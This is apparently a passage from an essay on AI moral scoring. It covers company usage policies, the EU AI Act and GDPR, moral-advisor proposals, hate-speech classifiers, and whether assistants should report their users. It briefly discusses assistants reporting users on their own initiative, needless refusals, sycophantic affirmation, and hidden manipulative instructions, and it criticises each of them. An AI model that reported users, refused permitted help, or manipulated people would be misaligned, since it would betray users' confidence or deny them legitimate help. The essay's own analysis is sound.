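| OpenAI | Bans rating or sorting people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data" | Bans "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" |
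| Anthropic | Bans scores for "trustworthiness or social behavior without notification or their consent" | Requires a qualified person to review recommendations on matters such as disciplining workers, and requires the user to tell the worker about the AI |
| Google | Doesn't mention social scoring, but bans content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" | Bans automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights "without human supervision" in areas such as employment |

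Ai2, the institute behind Delphi, has the narrowest rule on scoring. A company could give its customers moral scores without breaking the rule, because the company is not a public authority. Ai2's guidelines also exempt scientific research, and changes to them do not apply to tools that someone has already obtained.

OpenAI's clause is the broadest. It has no exception for consent and applies even if the score harms no one. Taken literally, it would stop Lena from asking ChatGPT whether her brother had behaved badly, since the answer would evaluate an individual based on his social behaviour. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend this, because the clause appears among privacy rules and gives social scoring and profiling as examples. But a manager could not tell from the wording where the limit falls between asking about one email and rating a whole team. OpenAI may also grant exceptions to particular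 partners.

The phrase "without notification or their consent" in Anthropic's policy can be read to mean that either is enough, so an employer could announce the scoring in the staff handbook and then begin. An earlier Anthropic policy barred businesses from scoring people's trustworthiness, and that clause had no such exception. The current policy separately requires consent for tracking people through their communications, which might well cover a staff chat, but few employees feel free to refuse.

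These companies also usually can't see how their answers are used. A request to rate fifty messages for kindness looks much the same whether it comes from a linguist or from a manager preparing annual reviews. Anyone who loses an account can switch to a model that runs on their own computer.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act applies whether or not anyone has agreed to it. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned several uses of AI, including three that relate to judging people. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the bans, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean.

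For the ban on social scoring to apply, an AI system must evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The resulting score must lead, or be capable of leading, to worse treatment. That treatment must also either take place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did. According to the guidelines, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label, so the label "wrong" could count. The ban can still apply when humans are involved if the AI's output plays "a sufficiently important role".

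The second ban is on predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Wiggin, a law firm, cites the Commission's example of police who make such predictions from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The Act still allows AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Thomson drew a similar distinction between evidence about what a defendant did and statistics about people like him. But the ban would not help Owen, because blaming a colleague in front of a client is not a crime.

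The third bans inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or physical behaviour. It therefore doesn't cover analysing the tone of written text, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025). Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) reports that it does cover keystrokes. An employer may not use AI to infer that Farida is angry from the rhythm of her typing, but this ban does not stop the employer from inferring it from the words she types.

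### High-risk systems and automated decisions

The AI Act permits another class of systems, called high-risk, under certain conditions. These include AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Makers of these systems must manage risks, check their data and make human oversight possible, and employers who use them must tell their staff.

Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, these rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

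Under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, a tool that materially influences an employment decision can be high-risk even if a human makes the final choice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). In examples listed by Faegre Drinker (2026), a tool that ranks job candidates is high-risk, but one that flags discriminatory words in job advertisements, and so labels a text rather than people, is not.

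The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already offers some protection. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

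If Ruth's firm were in the EU and its software cut Owen's bonus without anyone looking at the case, he would have a good claim under Article 22, even if the software were always accurate. The social scoring ban would probably not help him, because the software judged a single remark and not his behaviour over time. Having Ruth sign the reprimand without reading it would not help the firm much, since European data protection authorities do not count token human involvement.

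The Court of Justice has read Article 22 broadly. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay loans, and banks decided whether to lend. The court ruled in 2023 that the score can be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the court held in a later case that people are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind such a score. SCHUFA still sells credit scores, but neither it nor a bank can avoid Article 22 just by leaving the decision to the other.

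### A state score for citizens

The AI Act is clearest about governments. The European Commission gives the example of a municipality that scores residents' trustworthiness using factors such as late library books, rubbish left out on the wrong day and too little volunteering. Residents with low scores lose public benefits or come under closer surveillance. The Commission treats this as prohibited because the penalties are out of proportion to the behaviour.

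China's social credit system is the usual cautionary example. The national system consists largely of records and blacklists. One blacklist names people who have defied court judgments and can stop them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. Some cities, such as Rongcheng, have experimented with points for good and bad conduct. China has no nationwide score that combines many kinds of behaviour for every citizen, although Purcell and Bonnefon describe the system that way and many people believe it. Much of the system is ordinary record-keeping rather than AI, so a country could copy a good deal of it without breaking the AI Act's ban.

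European courts stopped some government systems before the Act existed. In 2020, a Dutch court found that SyRI, which combined official records to look for welfare fraud, was unlawful. Poland abandoned a system for profiling unemployed people after a court ruled it unconstitutional. Both governments had presented their systems as administrative tools, not as judgements of character, and a future moral score would probably be presented the same way.

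The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes. Police may also combine data about people's social behaviour from several contexts if the data are relevant to a crime and the treatment is proportionate.

### An employer rating staff messages

A company that runs a classifier on its staff chat would not break the emotion ban if it analysed only the text. A running total of alerts for each employee could count as a score over time, but the contexts are related because the company both collects and uses the messages at work. An employee who missed a promotion because of her alerts would therefore have to show that the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate. She might succeed if the alerts came from a few curt messages, or if most of them were false.

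The Commission's guidelines say that "specific employee evaluations" are not banned as such, provided they comply with other laws. But if an authority investigated, the company would have to show that the system worked as intended and that the consequences were justified. That would be hard if nobody had tested the classifier on the staff's messages. If the company also scored employees' private posts on social media, the ban would be much more likely to apply, because the data would come from an unrelated context.

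The GDPR is the employee's main protection until December 2027. The company needs a legal basis for analysing the messages and must tell staff what it is doing. Article 22 helps her only if the tool in effect makes a significant decision. In the firm that averaged the tool's score with a cautious manager's, the tool largely determined the ranking, so a court might find that the firm drew strongly on it. But if an alert only leads a manager to watch someone more closely, she may have no decision to challenge.

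### A dating site selling character scores

Purcell and Bonnefon suggest that people might let a company certify their morals so they can show the score on a dating profile or CV. Something similar has already been tried with babysitters.

In 2018, the Californian start-up Predictim offered parents an automated rating of any babysitter they were thinking of hiring. It scanned the sitter's posts on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, then rated risks including drug abuse, bullying and a bad attitude from 1 to 5. Sitters had to agree to the scan, but one who refused could expect to lose the job. After The Washington Post reported on the company that November, Facebook and Twitter restricted its access to their users' posts, and Predictim soon suspended the service, although no court or regulator had intervened.

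Predictim was easy to stop because it relied on data that other companies controlled. A dating site has its members' own messages, so other companies would have less power to stop it.

Whether the AI Act would stop the site depends on what it does with the scores. The European Commission says that unfavourable treatment need not cause any particular harm, and that rewarding some people can mean treating others less favourably. If the site calculated scores from years of social media posts and hid low scorers from search results, it could well break the ban. The members' consent would not in itself be a defence, because the ban has no exception for it.

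If the site only let members buy a score and display it, the case would be much less clear. Other members would decide whom to meet, and losing a date is probably not serious enough for Article 22 to apply. OpenAI would forbid the site to use its models for this, while Anthropic might allow it because the members had agreed. Neither the law nor the policies deal well with members who don't buy a score. Once most profiles display one, a profile without a score may look suspicious, and people who dislike the idea will feel pressure to buy one.

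But the high-risk rules will cover AI used in recruitment, so they would apply to an employer who used the same score to choose between candidates. A score built from private messages would also come from a context unrelated to hiring.

### Asking a chatbot about yourself

Hardly any of these rules apply when Lena asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to tell her brother's boss about his drinking. The AI Act puts no duties on people who use AI for personal purposes, and the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. The chatbot's provider still has duties under both laws, but a single answer to Lena is not social scoring. No company treats a family quarrel as high-risk, so nobody has to review the advice before she reads it.

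The AI Act bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. This might cover a chatbot with secret instructions to make its users more tolerant of some practice. But Teng and colleagues measured only a small shift towards leniency, which would be hard to describe as significant harm. The European Commission also distinguishes manipulation from open persuasion, which remains legal. Ordinary flattery would be hard to fit under the ban, even when it leaves both people in a quarrel convinced that they were right.

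Forbidding people to ask for advice would be strange, so this gap is mostly reasonable. But the same exemption covers Tomas's aunt, who uses the tool privately and harms someone else. Tomas has no practical way to find out about the label or contest it.

### Uses that no rule reaches

Private judgements of other people are the largest gap. A parent can run a daughter's boyfriend's messages through a chatbot, and a landlady can do the same with messages from a friend who wants to borrow money. If she checks a prospective tenant instead, the GDPR applies because she is acting in business, but she is unlikely to tell the tenant.

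Some professional uses are also not covered by the specific rules. The AI Act's high-risk list for education covers admissions, learning outcomes, the level of education a pupil should receive, and cheating in tests. A grade for general conduct may not fit any of these categories. It uses school data for a school purpose, so it is probably not social scoring unless the consequences are excessive. If a teacher properly reviews each grade, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply either. A school that used a freely available model with a standard licence would have no company policy to follow, though it would still have to obey the GDPR's general rules on pupils' data.

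Other uses are against the rules but hard to detect. A manager could paste a colleague's messages into a model on her own laptop, think worse of him afterwards and never mention it. Regulators have also had little practice enforcing the rules. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the social scoring ban, no authority had announced any action under it.

All of this law is European. It can apply to a foreign company that sells its system in the EU or uses the results there, but many countries have no equivalent bans. In those countries, an employer who downloads a public model may face no restriction except the sentence in the paper.

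## Which uses of moral judgement by machine remain defensible?

A ban on all moral labelling by machine would have drawbacks too. Some philosophers think that software could help people live by their own values. Other defenders point out that no human staff could read every post on a large website, or that a machine has no friends to favour. These arguments do not excuse Tomas's aunt, but they are reasons not to restrict every use in the same way.

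### An adviser for your own values

The best-known proposal comes from Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They begin with small failures, such as when someone who cares about the environment throws a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of, or someone who cares about animals chooses eggs by the picture on the box. People also make prejudiced judgements that conflict with their own principles, or fail to act on good judgements because they are weak-willed.

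The proposed adviser would take a user's principles, gather the relevant facts and work out which option fits those principles best. If she had no clear principles, it could ask her about various cases and infer some from her answers.

Giubilini and Savulescu model their artificial moral adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, has no stake in the matter, is dispassionate and is always consistent. Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, whereas the adviser's output would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", which is why they think it would strengthen people's autonomy.

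One worry is that the software would help a cruel person be cruel more efficiently. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that a panel of moral experts choose some basic filters, which might stop the software from ever recommending killing or stealing. They accept that its advice would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified.

Another worry is that people would reject surprising advice. If a woman wants to do as much good as possible, the adviser might recommend that she give away half her income. She could do so, give away a third instead, or decide that she doesn't hold such a demanding principle. Giubilini and Savulescu count this need to reconsider as an advantage, because it pushes her towards reflective equilibrium.

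Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, doubt that most users would reflect in this way. An "authority machine" tells users the moral answer, while an "inspiration machine" helps them see it for themselves, as a friend might point to the window instead of telling you that it is raining. They expect people to treat the proposed adviser as an authority, because users already trust the values they put into it and may feel that they have no more moral thinking to do. Users' moral skills could then fade, much as people who always use GPS lose their sense of direction.

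*Rage against the authority machines* favours a "Socratic" adviser, an idea from Lara and Deckers. The software would supply facts and point out vague concepts, contradictions and signs of bias, but leave the decision to the user.

The loss of moral skill is mostly a prediction so far. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, gives some support to both sides. The advice prompted participants to reason further, but they could also rely on it in ways that risked shifting responsibility away from themselves.

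Giubilini and Savulescu have since revised the proposal with three co-authors in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024), where they object that earlier designs treat a person's values as fixed. They imagine a language model, trained on a person's writing and past choices, that would infer how her values have changed. For example, an environmentalist whose family lives far away may not know whether the climate or her family matters more to her, and her record of flights and visits might help her find out. They say it is uncertain whether such a model is technically feasible.

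A model with such a record could also be hard to argue with. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz imagines it telling a user, "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) argues in reply that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and that 30 friends or a thorough diary could supply the same evidence. This is a good reply if the dispute is about what the user used to value, but a user who has just changed her mind for a good reason will also look like an exception to her own record.

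Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, adds that a model's answers may reflect ethical assumptions that neither its users nor its developers have noticed. He cites a finding that recent versions of ChatGPT give mainly utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. He also argues that moral advice has no agreed benchmark, whereas developers can test a cancer detector against known cases.

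The proposal is most convincing when the software does little moral judging. Finding a restaurant that buys from humane farms is mostly a search for facts, and the user has chosen the standard. A tool like Delphi instead predicts the opinions of crowdworkers the user has never met. A developer could therefore forbid people to use Delphi as an adviser without objecting to the restaurant finder.

### Strangers and biased bosses

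Defenders of moral scores could say that the scores would help decent people gain strangers' trust in large cities, by replacing the gossip that tells villagers who cheats and who keeps promises. Without that gossip, a city landlady knows almost nothing about her next tenant, and a swindler can move to another district and start again.

The need is real, but people already meet much of it with narrower records. An online seller's ratings cover his deliveries, a criminal record check lists convictions, and a reference comes from a named person who can answer questions. These records are imperfect, but they concern conduct that matters to the decision, and people can dispute particular entries. A landlady would learn little about whether a tenant pays the rent from a score based on his private messages.

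The argument from impartiality is stronger. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* points out that machines have no personal desires or self-interest, so developers can program them to apply the same rules to everyone. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, hope that AI can help correct ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgement, and use the allocation of donated kidneys as their test case.

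Suppose Ruth's predecessor, Martin, always forgave the colleagues he played golf with. Software with no data on who played golf could not make the same exceptions. It is also easier to test for bias, because the firm could run a thousand incident reports through it twice, changing only the names. Martin would never have agreed to review that many reports twice.

But a machine without self-interest can still be biased. Delphi's answers denied rights to homeless people more often than to most other groups. A fault in widely used software also affects far more people than the prejudice of one manager in one department.

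A firm could get much of the benefit by using software to check its managers' decisions rather than make them. The software could find pairs of similar incident reports where one employee received a warning and the other lost his job. Someone would then ask the manager why. The software would only have to detect that the two incidents were alike, which is easier than assessing how wrong either was.

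### Five questions

Five questions help separate the uses that people can defend from those they cannot:

1. Is a person being judged?
2. Did that person choose it?
3. What follows from an error?
4. Can the person contest the result?
5. Is the test a published rule or a moral label?

A published rule lets people know in advance what to avoid. If a website forbids racial slurs, a user can argue that his post didn't contain one. If the test is whether a classifier labels the post "immoral", he can't know beforehand what will count, and he has little basis for disputing the label.

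| Use | Person judged? | Chosen? | Cost of an error | Can they contest it? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying norms | No, if researchers report only totals | Usually not | A false claim about a group | Other researchers can | Moral label |
| Steering an AI system | Usually not | The user chose the system | A needless refusal or a harmful action | The user can rephrase or complain | Either |
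| Removing hate speech automatically | The author, in effect | Only by joining the site | A lost post or account | Only if the site hears appeals | Published rule, if the site has one |
| Flagging posts for human review | Not until someone reviews the post | Only by joining the site | Wasted reading or a missed post | Yes, if the reviewer listens | Published rule, if the site has one |
| Advice on one's own conduct | The person asking, and often someone absent | The person asking did | A bad decision, which may hurt others | Only the person asking can | Usually a moral label |
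| Reporting a user | Yes | No | An investigation or an arrest | Usually only afterwards | Depends on the company |

The answers do not add up to a score. Lack of consent hardly matters if nobody is being judged, and agreement to terms of service does not make up for the risk that an error could send the police to someone's house.

### Studying norms across large groups

Research on norms is the easiest use to defend. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) used 148 short cases to study when Americans think it is acceptable to break one of three rules, including one against jumping a queue. About 88% of respondents would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let someone skip an airport queue for a flight leaving in three hours.

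Jin and colleagues had a language model predict whether most people would allow an exception to a rule in each of a set of fictional stories. They wrote a prompt that led the model through the kind of reasoning psychologists think people use, and its F1 score was 6.2% higher than that of the best existing model. A psychologist could use such a model to find cases worth putting to real people, and a wrong prediction would not wrong anyone because the people in the stories are not real.

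Studies of real people's posts need more care. A total for a department of four employees is nearly a judgement of individuals, especially if only one of them writes anything. Researchers can also harm a group by publishing a false average, so they should have people check a sample of the labels before comparing, say, two religious communities.

### Filtering and steering an AI system

Jin and colleagues wanted to predict moral judgements mainly to make AI systems safer. Someone who asks a robot to fetch coffee does not want it to push people out of the way, but nobody can list every such exception in advance. A model of what people find acceptable could cover some of the unlisted exceptions.

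Jiang and colleagues tried something similar with stories. A language model proposed several possible next sentences, and Delphi's ratings determined which one to keep. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher on qualities such as care and fairness than stories from the strongest alternatives, and the language was no worse. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer a program away from harmful actions in a text-based game.

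Moral judgement tools can draw on written principles as well as crowd opinion. To correct some of Delphi's stranger mistakes, Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version that splits an act into parts and collects judgements of each. Some judgements come from Delphi and others from ten written moral principles, such as the one against killing. The program then searches for the set of judgements with the fewest contradictions. A user who disagrees with the result can at least read the ten principles.

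In all these cases the label applies to a machine's next step, so the system can discard a sentence without blaming anyone. This changes when the filter covers users' requests. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help a woman write a witness statement about an assault because the text is full of violence. The refusal leaves her without that help, and a message calling her request "immoral" would also insult her. Developers should name the rule behind a refusal and let the user explain what the text is for.

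### Hate speech and human review

Delphi also gave some early evidence that moral training helps models detect hate speech. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 100 examples from each of two collections of hateful and harmless text. It outperformed the best competing model by 4.05% on one collection and 5.81% on the other. When they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, its lead was 8.51% in one direction and 1.31% in the other. The competitors were the general language models from which the team had built Delphi, so the results show that the moral examples helped, but not that Delphi was better than a purpose-built detector. All these models are now obsolete.

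The argument for using some kind of detector is that there are so many posts. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, of which 2,000 break its published rule against hate speech. A classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest.

| | Posts that break the rule | Other posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 988,020 | 988,220 |

The classifier is very useful for choosing which posts moderators read, but it is very bad at deciding which ones to delete. If the site deletes everything the classifier flags, it will wrongly delete 9,980 posts a day. If moderators read the flagged posts first, they will find 1,800 violations among 11,780 posts, compared with about 24 if they read the same number at random.

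This works only if the moderators actually read the posts. They need enough time for each one and the power to overrule the classifier without justifying the decision to a manager. They should also read some posts the classifier did not flag, to learn what it misses. An author whose post quoted a slur to complain about it should be able to explain that to someone who can restore the post.

Automatic removal is easier to defend when delay would do serious harm, for instance when a post gives a family's address and calls on readers to attack them. Even then, the site can hide the post for an hour until a moderator has seen it, which harms an innocent author much less than losing an account.

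None of this justifies the staff chat classifier that alerted a manager to messages with low moral scores. The company had published no rule about the scores, and the manager who read the alerts also decided on promotions. If the company wants to stop threats and slurs, it can openly forbid them, search only for them, and send the results to someone outside the employee's line of management.

### Advice about your own conduct

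When Lena asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to tell her brother's boss about his drinking, she chooses to be judged and can argue with the answer. Forbidding her to ask would treat her as less capable than someone who asks a friend or reads an advice column. But bad advice may harm her brother, who has not agreed to the chatbot's involvement.

A good answer would therefore help her think about the case without declaring either of them right or wrong. The chatbot could ask what facts she has left out and what her brother would say. It could also describe how people who disagree about such cases defend their views. Richter observes that good friends and teachers do not approve of all our ideas, and he worries that chatbots mostly affirm what their users think. Questions about her brother's side would partly correct for this.

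If she then wants a plain opinion, the chatbot can reasonably give one, provided it makes clear that it has only her side of the story. The aunt's question about Tomas is harder to defend because she was deciding on a penalty for someone else.

### Should an AI assistant report its user?

Suppose a school bus driver asks his AI assistant, which can send emails, how to hide the smell of alcohol before his shift. Children may be in danger, so this is about as strong a case for reporting a user as one could invent.

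*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment on how language models answer questions about reporting crimes. In each case, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes were assault, fraud and burglary, each at four levels of severity. The assaults, for example, ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that put someone in hospital. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered one of three questions about each case: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" or "Do you report it?" Each model answered all 1,296 prompts three times.

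On average, the models answered yes to the first and third questions more than 90% of the time, but to the second only about half the time. Their answers favoured reporting more when the crime was more serious and less when the culprit was closer to the witness. Closeness had a large effect on their predictions of what people would do but little effect on their answers about what was right. For example, when the culprit in a burglary was the witness's best friend, o3-mini answered that it was right to report him but that people would not.

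The researchers call this gap an inconsistency, which seems too strong. A person can believe that reporting a friend is right, expect most people not to do it, and intend to do it herself. The more worrying possibility is that the models give loyalty too little weight. Many people think a sister has different duties from a passer-by, at least when the offence is minor, and the researchers note that some cultures consider such duties especially important.

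There is little evidence about real behaviour. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and their answers broadly matched the models' predictions, but they judged whether someone *should* report the crime, not whether people do. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how accurate the predictions are. A model that answers "yes" to a question about an imaginary crime may also behave differently when it has a real user and an email account.

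Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that an assistant that reports its user is breaking a confidence, not whistleblowing, because a whistleblower reveals an organisation's wrongdoing from the inside. They compare this to a doctor's duty of confidentiality, which has justified exceptions. They discuss two examples from earlier work, a smart speaker that records people planning a terrorist attack and a smart house that calls the police about a teenager's marijuana. In both cases they think governments need to decide what the device may do, and they favour very strong protection for privacy at home.

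Slavkovik and colleagues are more willing to let machines report the companies that make them than the people who use them. Software that manages consent on a website could warn the company when it collects data from people who refused, and could alert an auditor or regulator if nothing changed. Such reports would go through authorised channels, and someone would check them against the evidence, with safeguards against false reports. They deliberately exclude reports about users from this scheme, to avoid "random snitching".

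Their caution is justified, because even a very low error rate would affect many people. If an assistant handled 100 million conversations a day and wrongly reported one in a million, it would accuse 100 innocent people every day. Some would be novelists, and others worried relatives describing what someone else had done. People who knew about the reports might also stop asking for help, including those whom a good answer would have dissuaded from doing harm.

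The assistant can instead refuse to help Lena's brother hide the smell of alcohol, warn him that he could kill someone, and urge him to call in sick. If a company wants to go further, it should publish a narrow rule about imminent threats to life and tell users about it before they confide anything. A trained person should then read the conversation and, if there is time, contact the user before calling anyone else, because the brother might be drunk and on his way to the depot, or he might be rehearsing a part in a play.
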